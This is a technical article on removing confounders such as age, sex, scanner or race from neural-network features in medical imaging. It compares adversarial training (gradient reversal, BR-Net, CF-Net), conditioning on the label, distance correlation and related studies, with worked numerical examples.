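# Removing confounder effects from neural-network features: adversarial, disentanglement, correlation and normalisation methods compared

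## How a neural network comes to encode a confounder

Confounder removal is a set of machine-learning techniques for stopping a neural network from basing its predictions on a variable that is only correlated with the right answer in the training data. The problem is most familiar from medical imaging. If a hospital collects scans of patients and healthy volunteers, and the patients are older or were scanned on a different machine, a network can learn to recognise age or the scanner instead of the disease. It may then do well in the hospital's own tests but badly elsewhere.

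Four families of methods try to keep a confounder out of a network's features, the numbers that a layer computes from an input and passes to the next layer. Adversarial training trains a second network to predict the confounder from the features, and trains the first network to make those predictions fail. Disentanglement reserves part of the representation for the confounder so that the rest need not encode it. Correlation penalties add a term to the training objective that grows with the statistical dependence between the features and the confounder. Metadata normalisation fits a regression inside the network and subtracts the part of the features that the confounder explains.

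### Confounders, protected variables and mediators

A confounder is a variable that influences both the input and the label and so creates an association between them that is not the one under study. *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications* (Zhao, Adeli and Pohl, 2020) gives an example in which a network had to distinguish people with HIV from healthy controls using only brain scans. The 122 patients were 51 years old on average, and the 223 controls were 45. Brains change with age, with or without HIV, so a network could beat chance by estimating age and predicting HIV for the older-looking brains. Age is associated with the diagnosis here because of who was in the study, but the network can use the association whatever its cause.

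A protected variable is an attribute such as sex or race on which predictions should not depend, for legal or ethical reasons. *Metadata Normalization* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of software that classifies gender from photographs of faces, where skin shade strongly affects how well the software does. The same variable can be both a confounder and a protected variable. A confounder has to be removed because relying on it will give wrong answers on other data, while a protected variable may have to be removed even where using it would make the answers more accurate. Lu and colleagues call both metadata, meaning recorded facts about a sample, such as age or scanner, that are not part of the network's input.

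A mediator lies on the path by which one variable affects another, so removing it removes part of the effect the network should detect. In the HIV example, a person's age in years is a confounder. HIV infection can also speed up the ageing of the brain, which shows on the scan, and this extra ageing is a mediator. A method that removes everything resembling age will remove the mediator along with the confounder.

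### Why training picks the variable up

A network learns by gradient descent: it adjusts its weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions on the training data. The loss contains no information about which patterns are medically meaningful. If the network can infer a variable from the input, and the variable correlates with the label, then using it will lower the loss, unless other features already account for the label completely. (The formal account treats this as a case of omitted variable bias.)

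Take 1,000 training scans in which diagnosis and age agree 95% of the time:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 475 | 25 |
| Ill | 25 | 475 |

A rule that calls every older person ill and every younger person healthy is right for 950 of these 1,000 people, an accuracy of 95%, without using any information about the disease. On balanced data, with 250 people in each combination of age group and diagnosis, its accuracy is 50%. At a hospital where 95% of the ill are young and 95% of the healthy are old, it falls to 5%. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) uses a reversal of this kind to illustrate shortcut learning, the reliance on correlations that predict the label in the training data but have no causal bearing on it. The usual check, testing on a random held-out part of the data, would not expose the rule, because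 age and diagnosis have the same 95% agreement there.

Real scans also contain some sign of the disease. Suppose this sign is right 80% of the time in both young and old people. The table below gives the lowest training loss a network can reach with each source of information. The loss is cross-entropy, the standard choice for classification, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct answer.

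| Information used | Training loss | Accuracy, training data | Accuracy, balanced | Accuracy, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Disease sign | 0.500 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Age | 0.199 | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Both | 0.160 | 95% | 50% | 5% |

Gradient descent will move the network toward the solution in the last row, which does no better outside the training data than the row for age alone. The best way to combine age and the disease sign is to add their log-odds, which are ln 19 (about 2.9) for age and ln 4 (about 1.4) for the disease sign. Because age has the larger log-odds, it determines the decision whenever the two disagree. The network has in some sense learned the disease, but that knowledge changes only its confidence and never its decision.

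Something like this happened in the HIV study. Zhao and colleagues trained a convolutional network with no protection against age, then tested it on a subset in which patients and controls had the same age distribution. It correctly identified only 36.3% of the younger patients, who correspond to the small "ill and younger" cell above. The researchers then trained a new predictor on the network's features, and its age estimates for healthy controls had a correlation of 0.95 with their actual ages.

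A confounder also seems to be most dangerous when the network can detect it more easily than the label. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) tested a version of the two-by-two example on ultrasound videos of the heart. They trained networks to predict whether a patient was White, using training sets in which sex was associated with race to a chosen degree, from 50% (no association) to 100%. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC for race was 0.57 when sex was balanced and climbed towards 0.84, the level the networks reached when predicting sex itself, as the association approached 100%. Confounding by age had the same effect. When the networks predicted sex instead, their AUC stayed between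 0.81 and 0.83 however strongly sex was associated with race. Sex is much easier to detect than race in a heart ultrasound, so the networks used sex to predict race but gained almost nothing from race when predicting sex.

### Why older remedies do not carry over

The simplest statistical tool for handling a confounder such as age is matching, which keeps only patients and controls of similar age. In the example above, the small cells hold 25 people each, so a fully matched sample has 100 scans out of 1,000. Deep networks need large training sets, so discarding nine tenths of the data is a serious drawback. In *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026), matching on age in a glaucoma dataset of 420 eyes left 79 pairs, too few to match on sex as well. Stratification, which analyses each age group separately, keeps all the data but leaves each group imbalanced (475 healthy to 25 ill among the younger),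 and the number of groups doubles with every further yes-or-no confounder.

The other classical tool is residualisation, which regresses a measurement on the confounder and keeps only what the regression does not explain. If *f* is the volume of some brain structure and *c* is age, one fits *f* = α + β*c* + *r* and passes *r* to the classifier. This works well for a fixed table of measurements. But a network trained end to end, from raw image to diagnosis, computes its own features and changes them at every training step, so coefficients that fitted before a step no longer fit after it. One could run the regression on the raw pixels instead, but Lu and colleagues point out that a linear model of this kind cannot capture the spatial structure of an image. They instead residualise inside the network while it trains.

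Batch normalisation, a step in most image networks, adjusts the features during training but does not remove the effect of a confounder such as age. It subtracts each feature's mean over the current batch of samples and divides by its standard deviation. Because it applies the same shift and scaling to every sample in the batch, whatever the person's age, the feature's correlation with age does not change. If a feature is one standard deviation higher in older people before the step, it is still one standard deviation higher afterwards. Lu and colleagues make the general point that batch normalisation and related methods do not use the metadata.

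### Marginal and conditional independence

"Removing" a confounder can mean two things, and much of the difference between methods is due to which one their designers meant. In what follows, *F* denotes the features, *c* the confounder and *y* the label.

Marginal independence, *F* ⫫ *c*, requires the features to have the same distribution at every value of the confounder. If the confounder is age, nobody could then guess a person's age from the features better than chance. Conditional independence, *F* ⫫ *c* | *y*, requires this only among people with the same label, for example among the healthy and, separately, among the ill. The features then carry no information about the confounder beyond what the label already gives.

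The difference is large in the example of 1,000 scans. Under marginal independence, any classifier that works from the features must call the same share of younger and older people ill. If it calls half of each group ill, it can get at most 275 of the 500 older people right: 250 of the 475 who are ill and all 25 who are healthy. The younger group has the opposite proportions, so the maximum there is also 275. The total is 550 out of 1,000, or 55%, and no other share does better. Marginal independence therefore rules out a perfect diagnosis, which would call 95% of the older people and 5% of the younger people ill.

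Conditional independence allows a perfect diagnosis. If the feature equals the true label, it takes the same value for young and old among the ill, and accuracy can reach 100%. The age-only rule violates conditional independence, as it should, because it still separates young from old completely among the ill. Zhao and colleagues argue for the conditional version for this reason, since the aim is to remove the direct link between features and confounder while keeping the indirect link through the label.

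Marginal independence conflicts with accuracy because of how the sample was drawn, not because of the disease itself. On balanced data, a perfect diagnosis is independent of age both marginally and conditional on the true diagnosis. Rebalancing, which resamples the training data until label and confounder are no longer associated, can therefore allow marginal independence without a loss of accuracy.

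Testing features with a probe, a new predictor trained on the finished features to see whether the confounder is still readable, can mislead. The disease sign from the earlier example is right 80% of the time in both age groups and has no direct link to age. Yet in the training data, the sign can be used to guess age correctly 77% of the time (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2), because the ill are mostly old. A probe run on the whole sample would therefore flag the sign, while a probe run separately among the healthy and among the ill would not.

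### Measuring dependence with distance correlation

Ordinary correlation detects only straight-line relationships between two single variables. Features have hundreds of dimensions, and their relationship to a confounder can take any shape, so several of the methods use distance correlation instead. Müller and Berens use it as a training penalty and give the formula, while Lu and colleagues use its square, dcor², as their main measure of how much of the confounder remains. The calculation has four steps.

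1. For every pair of samples *i* and *j*, compute the distance between their features, *a*ᵢⱼ, and the distance between their confounder values, *b*ᵢⱼ.
2. Centre both tables of distances. From each entry subtract its row mean and its column mean, then add back the mean of the whole table. Call the results *A*ᵢⱼ and *B*ᵢⱼ.
3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and average over all *N*² entries. This gives the squared distance covariance, dCov²(*F*, *c*) = (1/*N*²) Σ *A*ᵢⱼ*B*ᵢⱼ. It is large when pairs that lie unusually far apart in age also lie unusually far apart in their features.
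4. Divide by √(dCov²(*F*, *F*) · dCov²(*c*, *c*)). The result is dcor², which runs from 0 to 1.

In the underlying population, dcor² is zero only if the features and confounder are independent. For example, if a feature is equally high in the youngest and oldest of three age groups of equal size and spacing, and low in the middle group, its ordinary correlation with age is zero, but dcor² is about 0.32.

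Distance correlation measures marginal dependence, so zero is not always the right target. In the 1,000 scans, a feature that equals the true diagnosis has a dcor² of 0.81 with age, and removing the confounder should not lower that value. The measure is a fair test of confounding only on balanced data or within one class. A low value can also understate how much the features encode about age. Zhao and colleagues report a distance correlation of 0.21 between age and the features of their unprotected network, yet a trained predictor recovered age from the same kind of features with a correlation of 0.95. This is probably because distances between samples pool all feature dimensions, including the many unrelated to age, whereas a trained predictor can pick out the few that are related.

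### Demographic variables in medical-image features

The best-known evidence that networks encode unintended variables concerns race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that networks trained to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays reach AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, although radiologists generally believe that race cannot be read from such images. The obvious explanations do not account for this performance. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the patients' diagnoses at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together only 0.65. The networks could still predict race from heavily filtered images, and in most cases they did nearly as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole.

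Those networks were trained to predict race, so they show that the images contain information about race, but not that a diagnostic network encodes it. An experiment in *Reading Race* (2021), the preprint of the same work, comes closer to showing that. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues trained a network to detect disease in chest X-rays, froze its weights, then replaced the last layer and trained only the new one to predict race. It reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. A network trained to re-identify individual patients reached 0.83.

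This looks like strong evidence that disease training teaches a network race. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed that it is weaker than it looks. They repeated the frozen-layer test with networks that could not have learned race from disease labels:

| Frozen network | AUC for race, CheXpert X-rays |
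|---|---|
| Trained on disease, all patients | 0.78–0.80 |
| Trained on disease, White patients only | 0.77–0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77–0.79 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.67–0.75 |

A new layer can predict race as well from the features of a network that has never seen an X-ray as from those of one trained on tens of thousands of them. General-purpose image features keep enough of the picture for this, and even random features keep a good part of it. Finding race in a network's features is therefore necessary, but far from sufficient, to show that the network uses race. Its predictions also depend on the weights in its last layer, which may give the race-related directions no weight. Glocker and colleagues saw no obvious pattern by race or sex along the main direction of disease in the disease network's features, although they warn that visual inspection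 can miss weak associations. They did see a pattern by age, with younger patients grouped near "no finding".

Later work has traced part of the race signal to how hospitals take the images. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite view position as a major contributor. Their disease network, trained only on frontal images with one image per patient and standard augmentation, gave a race AUC of 0.64. This is only roughly comparable with the earlier studies' AUCs of around 0.8, because the datasets and test sets differ.

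Foundation models also encode demographic variables. These are large networks that learn general-purpose features from big image collections, mostly without diagnostic labels. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero, a foundation model trained on chest X-rays and their written reports. A simple classifier trained on the model's frozen features identified women with an AUC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78. Three experienced radiologists did little better than chance at identifying race from the same 480 images.

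It is harder to establish whether diagnoses rely on these variables, and the answer seems to depend on the variable. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of chest X-ray networks and found that those which encoded a demographic attribute more strongly also had larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlations ranged from 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung to 0.82 for age in the "no finding" task. The researchers note that encoding an attribute does not prove that a network uses it, and a correlation across models cannot show this either.

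Sharma tested more directly whether classifiers use age and sex, by deleting the directions for both from the features of six foundation models and retraining a simple disease classifier on the rest. AUC fell in all 12 combinations of model and disease task, by up to 0.09 for glaucoma. A fall could mean that the classifier had been using age as a stand-in for disease, or that glaucoma and ageing change the eye in similar ways, so that deleting the age direction also removes information about glaucoma. Sharma therefore repeated the test on patients matched so that demographics no longer predicted the diagnosis. No setting then showed a loss above the test's resolution of 0.005 AUC, which suggests that the classifiers had been using age and sex as shortcuts. Fine-tuning one of the models on the small glaucoma dataset, where the patients were older than the controls, left its AUC unchanged but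 nearly doubled how strongly its glaucoma score followed age in healthy eyes.

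## Adversarial training: CF-Net and age in brain scans

A probe tests for a confounder after training, whereas adversarial training includes a similar predictor, the adversary, in the training itself. The feature extractor, which computes the features, updates its weights to make the adversary's predictions of the confounder worse, while the adversary keeps adjusting to the new features. If the adversary ends up no better than chance, the features contain no information about the confounder that this adversary could use.

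Zhao and colleagues designed a version for medical images, CF-Net (confounder-free neural network), and tested it on the HIV scans in which the patients were older than the controls. CF-Net combines the competition between networks, which comes from research on domain adaptation, with a correlation-based loss from an earlier network called BR-Net.

### Gradient reversal

In domain adaptation, a network learns from labelled images of one kind, such as computer-generated house numbers, and then has to work on unlabelled images of another kind, such as photographs of real house numbers. The variable to remove is the domain, meaning the kind of image. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) starts from a theorem that gives an upper bound on the error in the new domain, which grows with the error in the old domain and with how well a classifier can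 tell the two domains apart. Ganin and colleagues therefore trained the network to produce features from which a classifier could not tell the domain.

Let *L*ᵧ be the loss of the label predictor and *L*_d the loss of the adversary. Training looks for a saddle point of

*E* = *L*ᵧ − λ*L*_d,

which is a minimum with respect to the weights of the feature extractor and label predictor, and a maximum with respect to the weights of the adversary. Because *L*_d has a minus sign, maximising *E* makes the adversary more accurate, while minimising it makes the adversary less accurate. The number λ sets how much weight removal gets relative to the main task. With learning rate μ, the updates are:

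- feature extractor: θ_f ← θ_f − μ(∂*L*ᵧ/∂θ_f − λ ∂*L*_d/∂θ_f)
- label predictor: θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂*L*ᵧ/∂θ_y
- adversary: θ_d ← θ_d − μλ ∂*L*_d/∂θ_d

These updates are ordinary gradient descent except for the minus sign in the first. Ganin and colleagues produce it with a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the adversary. The layer passes the features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient on its way back, so standard software can train all three parts in a single pass. In their image experiments, they also raised the λ in the first update gradually from 0 to 1, because an untrained adversary gives mostly noise. λ reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 by halfway.

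The method helped in most of the image tests. A network trained on handwritten digits correctly classified 52.3% of digits blended into colour photographs, and adversarial training raised this to 76.7%. Training directly on the blended images with their labels gave 96.0%. But the method failed to adapt a network from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers. The 2026 benchmark by Müller and Berens still uses the same min-max scheme as its adversarial method.

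Gradient reversal can fail to remove a confounder because it trains the feature extractor to increase the adversary's loss. An adversary that assigns equal probability to two categories has a cross-entropy loss of 0.693, but the extractor can push the loss higher by making the adversary confidently wrong. Features that make it reliably wrong still encode the confounder. Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, encountered this problem when they tried to remove scanner information from brain-scan features. With two datasets, the adversary identified the scanner correctly only 7.2% of the time, so reversing its answers would have given 92.8% accuracy.

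Dinsdale and colleagues got better results by replacing the reversed loss with a confusion loss, which is lowest when the adversary gives every scanner the same probability. They trained a network to predict age from the scans of three datasets, then trained a scanner classifier to convergence on the frozen features. The classifier was 34% accurate, compared with 33% for chance and 96% when the network was trained without the adversary. The average error in predicted age rose slightly on the largest dataset, from 3.24 to 3.38 years, and fell on the other two, from 4.19 to 3.90 and from 2.89 to 2.56.

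### BR-Net and squared correlation

Unlike scanner identity, which is a category, age is a number, and the usual loss for predicting a number is squared error. Squared error is a poor adversarial target because it has no upper limit. The feature extractor can keep raising it by shifting or stretching the features until the adversary predicts impossible ages such as 500, without erasing any information about age. Dinsdale and colleagues avoided squared error by dividing age into one-year bins and spreading each person's true age over the neighbouring bins, so that a near miss counted as partly right.

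*Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias* (Adeli et al., 2019) introduced BR-Net, which handles numerical confounders directly. Its adversary outputs one number per sample, *ĉ*, and its score is the squared correlation between *ĉ* and the true confounder *c*. Training adjusts the adversary to raise this score and the feature extractor to lower it. The score stays between 0 and 1 even if the predictions are shifted or rescaled. Squaring the correlation also removes the incentive to make the adversary systematically wrong, because a perfectly inverted prediction, with a correlation of −1, gets the same score as a perfect one.

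The drawback is that a correlation has to be computed over a batch of samples, and small batches give a noisy signal. When predicted and true ages are unrelated, the squared correlation will still average about 1/63, or 0.016, by chance in a batch of 64 people, and 1/7, or 0.14, in a batch of 8.

What the squared correlation guarantees is mean independence. The best possible adversary outputs E[*c* | *F*], the average confounder value among samples with features *F*, and its score is

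Var(E[*c* | *F*]) / Var(*c*).

If this is zero, E[*c* | *F*] is the same for all features. If the confounder is age, for example, knowing someone's features does not change the best estimate of their age. This rules out any relationship, linear or nonlinear, in which the average of the confounder changes with the features.

Mean independence does not rule out other kinds of dependence. In the earlier example, a feature is high in the youngest and oldest of three equally spaced age groups and low in the middle one. People with high values and people with low values have the same average age, so even a perfect adversary scores zero, but the feature still identifies exactly who is in the middle group. *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that BR-Net's criterion can be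 zero while the features and the confounder are still dependent. For a yes-or-no confounder coded as 0 and 1, mean independence does imply full independence, because the confounder's average is the probability of a "yes", which determines its whole distribution.

The guarantee also assumes the best possible adversary. A real adversary has limited size and training, so a score of zero may only mean that it failed to detect confounder information still in the features.

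### How CF-Net works

CF-Net has three subnetworks. The feature extractor turns a scan of 64 × 64 × 64 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) into 4,096 features. The predictor computes the diagnosis from these features, and the confounder predictor, or adversary, estimates age from them. The predictor and the adversary have two layers each. Diagnosing a new patient requires only the feature extractor and the predictor.

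The objective is

min over θ_fe, θ_p and max over θ_cp of *L*_p − λ*L*_cp, with *L*_cp = −corr²(*c*, *ĉ*),

where θ_fe, θ_p and θ_cp are the weights of the feature extractor, predictor and confounder predictor, and *L*_p is the loss on the main task. The two minus signs cancel, so the objective is the same as *L*_p + λ corr²(*c*, *ĉ*). If the adversary's estimates have a correlation of 0.9 with true age, the second term is 0.81λ. Maximising over the adversary's weights raises this term, and minimising over the feature extractor's weights lowers it. The predictor's weights affect only *L*_p. Zhao and colleagues set λ to 1.

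Each iteration has three updates:

1. Take a batch from all the training data and update the feature extractor and predictor to lower *L*_p.
2. Keep the feature extractor fixed, take a batch from a restricted group of samples, and update the adversary to raise its squared correlation with the confounder.
3. Keep the adversary fixed and update the feature extractor to lower that correlation, again on a batch from the restricted group.

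CF-Net differs from BR-Net, which aimed at marginal independence, mainly in its use of the restricted group. Zhao and colleagues call this group the *y*-conditioned cohort, meaning a set of training samples in which label and confounder are unrelated. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the simplest cohort is everyone with the same diagnosis.

In the example of 1,000 scans, the cohort could be the 500 healthy people, of whom 475 are younger and 25 older. A feature that equals the true diagnosis has the same value for all 500, so the adversary cannot use it to predict age, and the feature is not penalised. A feature that tracks age is penalised because it separates the 25 from the 475. If the adversary were trained on all 1,000 scans, it could infer age from the diagnosis with 95% accuracy, and the penalty would push the feature extractor away from the correct diagnosis.

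In the HIV experiment, the penalty applied only to the healthy controls, who show normal ageing without the extra ageing that HIV can cause. This enforces less than full conditional independence, because a feature that varied with age only among patients would not be penalised.

### HIV diagnosis with age as the confounder

Zhao and colleagues compared CF-Net with the same network without the adversary, using the 122 patients and 223 controls. They trained on four fifths of the people and tested on the rest, repeating this with a different fifth until everyone had been in a test set. They added slightly shifted and rotated copies of the scans to bring each group to 1,024 training images.

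On the whole sample, CF-Net had a balanced accuracy of 74.1% and the standard network 71.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.068). The age-matched subset of 122 patients and 122 controls is a fairer test. In the table below, recall is the share of patients the network correctly identified, and the younger and older groups are split at 50.4 years.

| Age-matched subset | Standard network | CF-Net |
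|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, everyone | 68.4% | 74.2% |
| Balanced accuracy, younger | 59.7% | 69.0% |
| Balanced accuracy, older | 75.3% | 82.4% |
| Recall, everyone | 52.5% | 75.4% |
| Recall, younger | 36.3% | 62.7% |
| Recall, older | 65.7% | 76.4% |

The differences in balanced accuracy were significant for the whole group (*p* = 0.035) and for the younger group (*p* = 0.045), but not for the older group. CF-Net correctly identified many more young patients than the standard network did. This narrowed the gap in recall between older and younger patients from 29 percentage points to 14, but did not eliminate it.

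Despite this improvement, CF-Net misclassified more healthy people than the standard network did. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of controls correctly classified as healthy, so the published figures imply that this share fell from about 84% to 73%. The standard network was biased towards classifying people as healthy, and CF-Net largely corrected this.

The features changed more than the accuracy did. When Zhao and colleagues trained a new age predictor on CF-Net's features, the correlation between predicted and true age was 0.12, not significantly different from zero, compared with 0.95 for the standard network. The distance correlation between features and age fell from 0.21 to 0.07. This is good evidence that CF-Net removed most of the age information that a network like the adversary could use. However, the new predictor had the same architecture as the adversary,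 and a different architecture might recover more.

Maps of the image regions that most influenced the diagnosis support the same conclusion. The standard network relied on areas near the ventricles and the cerebellum, which change with normal ageing. CF-Net relied more on the precentral and postcentral gyri, the brain's main movement and touch areas, which other studies have linked to HIV.

### Sex from adolescent brain scans

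The second experiment shows how much the result can depend on the choice of cohort. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to predict sex from the brain scans of 334 boys and 340 girls aged 12 to 21. The boys and girls were similar in age, but the girls were further into puberty, averaging 3.41 on a pubertal development scale against 2.86 for the boys. A network could therefore use signs of puberty to predict sex.

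Here neither sex was an obvious choice for training the adversary, so the researchers tried boys only, girls only and both together. The matched subset in the table contains 200 boys and 200 girls with the same distribution of puberty scores. A score of 3.2 divides early from late puberty.

| Adversary trained on | Balanced accuracy, whole sample | Matched subset | Early puberty | Late puberty | Recall, early-puberty girls |
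|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 90.3% | 87.3% | 79.5% | 90.6% | 68.1% |
| Boys and girls | 83.0% | 83.3% | 74.1% | 87.3% | 56.5% |
| Girls only | 85.2% | 84.3% | 78.2% | 89.0% | 58.0% |
| Boys only | 88.8% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 93.0% | 87.0% |

All three versions of CF-Net did worse than the standard network on the whole sample. This would be expected if, as Zhao and colleagues believe, part of the standard network's accuracy came from puberty. In the matched subset, which is more informative, training the adversary on boys raised accuracy slightly and greatly reduced the gap between early and late puberty. Training the adversary on girls, or on everyone, lowered accuracy and made the network even more likely to mistake girls in early puberty for boys.

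The researchers attribute this to the range of puberty scores, which covered the whole scale among boys but included few low scores among girls. An adversary trained on girls has few examples of early puberty to learn from, so it does little to make the feature extractor remove signs of it. When the adversary is trained on both sexes, sex itself helps to predict puberty, so the penalty works against the main task.

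The HIV controls were a good choice by the same standard, since their ages had a standard deviation of 17 years, compared with 8.3 for the patients. Choosing the cohort by comparing test results, like those in the table, would make the method look better than it is, but a researcher can avoid this by checking the age range before training.

### Bone age from hand X-rays

In the third experiment, Zhao and colleagues predicted a numerical label, bone age, which measures how mature the skeleton is. They used 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, 9,458 for training and 3,153 for testing. Sex was the confounder, since the 6,833 boys had an average bone age of 134.8 months and the 5,778 girls had an average of 118.7.

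Because bone age is a numerical label, few children would share the same value. The researchers therefore took the children with bone ages between 75 and 175 months and drew 1,000 boys and 1,000 girls, with repeats, from each ten-month interval. This gave the adversary 10,000 boys and 10,000 girls with matching bone ages, which amounts to rebalancing its data without changing the main task's data. The adversary acted only on an attention module, which weights different parts of the image. The layers before the module came from a network trained on everyday photographs and stayed fixed.

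The standard network's average error was 13.8 months, and CF-Net's was 11.2. Training the adversary on all children, without matching, gave an error similar to the standard network's. CF-Net also reduced the difference between its predictions for boys and girls.

This improvement probably has a different cause from the one in the HIV experiment. If the standard network had used sex as a shortcut, it should have overestimated the age of boys, who were older on average, but it overestimated the age of girls relative to boys. This is probably because girls' skeletons mature earlier, so a girl's hand resembles an older boy's, and a network that ignores sex will estimate her age as too high. Requiring the features to look alike for boys and girls of the same bone age would correct this error. That would also explain why accuracy rose on test data with the same mix of boys and girls as the training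 data, where removing a useful shortcut would normally lower it.

### How much conditioning on the label helps

Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the cohort is crucial, and Reimers and colleagues support this with a proof and a more controlled experiment. They prove that when all relationships are linear and the training data are biased, a perfect classifier satisfies conditional but not marginal independence, as the 1,000 scans illustrated. The proof also shows how a marginal penalty does harm. Suppose the label is ζ*S*, where *S* is the real signal in an image, and the confounder is α*S* plus a part unrelated to *S*. A perfect classifier's covariance with the confounder is then ζα Var(*S*). Training can lower this covariance by making ζ smaller, which weakens the classifier's link to the real signal.

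The experiment used 600 small images of crosses and squares. In training, every cross was green and every square violet, but in the test images colour and shape were unrelated. The experiment compared BR-Net's loss with versions that each changed one thing. Maximum correlation also transforms the confounder, so it can detect dependence that mean independence leaves. Partial correlation first removes the variation that the label explains.

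| Loss | Accuracy, shape as label | Accuracy, colour as label |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BR-Net's correlation | 74.7% | 77.6% |
| Maximum correlation | 75.7% | 80.7% |
| Partial correlation | 83.6% | 83.0% |
| Maximum partial correlation | 85.4% | 86.7% |

Conditioning on the label improved results by 8.9 points when shape was the label and 5.4 when colour was, while closing the gap in mean independence improved them by only 1.0 and 3.1. BR-Net's original loss did worse than using no adversary. However, the researchers chose the training settings using an unbiased validation set, which someone with only biased data would not have.

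The gains were smaller on photographs of cats and dogs, where the confounder was fur colour (dark or light). When 90% of the dogs and 10% of the cats in the training data were dark, accuracy on unbiased test images was 77.3% without an adversary, 74.3% with BR-Net's loss and 79.1% with a conditional loss. Across the other partly biased training sets, the conditional loss changed accuracy by −1.0 to +1.6 points compared with no adversary. On these photographs, conditioning mostly avoided the loss of accuracy caused by BR-Net's marginal penalty, but improved little on using no adversary.

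### When the groups do not overlap

Conditioning on the label works only if the confounder varies among people with the same label. Suppose every ill person in the training data is old and every healthy person is young. Everyone with the same diagnosis is then in the same age group, so an adversary has no age difference to predict, and even features that encode only age group satisfy conditional independence. Marginal independence, by contrast, rules out any useful diagnosis, because telling ill from healthy in this data is the same as telling old from young.

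The cat and dog photographs show this. When all the dogs in the training data were dark and all the cats light, or the reverse, every method scored between 59% and 63% on unbiased test images, and none clearly beat the network without an adversary. The crosses and squares also had fully separated colours, but conditioning helped there because the exact shade varied slightly from image to image. An adversary could learn to detect small changes in shade, and removing that information from the features seems to have reduced the network's use of colour in general. Exact age might work in the same way if it varied within each diagnosis, but the network would have to extrapolate from ageing within each group to the difference between the groups. Zhao and colleagues warn that when the groups do not overlap, no purely data-driven method is guaranteed to remove the bias.

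Dinsdale and colleagues tested the effect of a small overlap in age between datasets. They trained networks to predict age from two brain-scan datasets, UK Biobank and OASIS, with the scanner as the confounder. They selected people so that the datasets shared an age range of only 5, 10 or 15 years. They trained the main task on all of these people, and the adversary either on all of them or only on those in the shared range. The test sets covered the full range of ages.

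| Shared age range | Adversary trained on | Error, UK Biobank (years) | Error, OASIS (years) | Scanner accuracy (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | No adversary | 16.5 | 15.5 | 100% |
| 5 years | Everyone | 6.11 | 4.44 | 58% |
| 5 years | Shared range | 5.49 | 4.37 | 53% |
| 10 years | No adversary | 9.66 | 13.6 | 100% |
| 10 years | Everyone | 4.20 | 4.29 | 56% |
| 10 years | Shared range | 3.93 | 4.04 | 52% |
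| 15 years | No adversary | 8.91 | 10.4 | 100% |
| 15 years | Everyone | 3.82 | 4.39 | 57% |
| 15 years | Shared range | 3.75 | 3.99 | 50% |

Adding the adversary brought the largest improvement, and restricting it to the shared age range brought a smaller one. A five-year overlap was enough to remove most of the scanner information, but the errors were larger than with a wider overlap. Dinsdale and colleagues expect that with no overlap, the method would remove information about age along with information about the scanner. They propose collecting extra scans from each machine with the same settings. These scans need no labels for the main task, because training the adversary only requires a record of which scanner produced each one.

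### Why adversarial training is unstable

Ordinary training minimises a single loss. In adversarial training, each network's updates change the other's loss, so the weights can circle around a solution instead of settling there. Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, analysed gradient reversal as a game with three players: the feature extractor, the label predictor and the adversary. A solution is a point where no player can lower its own loss by slightly changing its own weights. They proved that gradient descent may fail to converge to such a point unless the learning rate stays below a limit.

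A game with two numbers shows why. Let *x* be chosen to minimise, and *y* to maximise, the function

0.05*x*² + *xy* − 0.05*y*².

The solution is *x* = *y* = 0. Without the middle term, the two numbers would not affect each other, and gradient descent would converge for any learning rate below 20. With the middle term, every step also moves the point sideways around the solution, and the limit on the learning rate drops to about 0.2. Above that, each step moves the point further from the solution.

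Acuna and colleagues replaced gradient descent with Runge–Kutta methods, which follow a curved path more accurately by evaluating the gradient at several points within each step. This allowed higher learning rates and improved accuracy in the new domain by up to 3.5%, with fewer than half the training iterations. They tested this on domain adaptation, so the size of the gain may differ for confounders such as age.

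Most work on confounders has changed the order of the updates instead. CF-Net alternates between updating the adversary and the feature extractor. The method in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) trains the adversary until it is optimal before each round of training the classifier against it. Dinsdale and colleagues first train the main network and the adversary without removing scanner information, so that the adversary can already identify the scanner when adversarial training starts. Their three updates per batch increase training time from 0.88 to 1.53 seconds per batch but don't slow the finished network.

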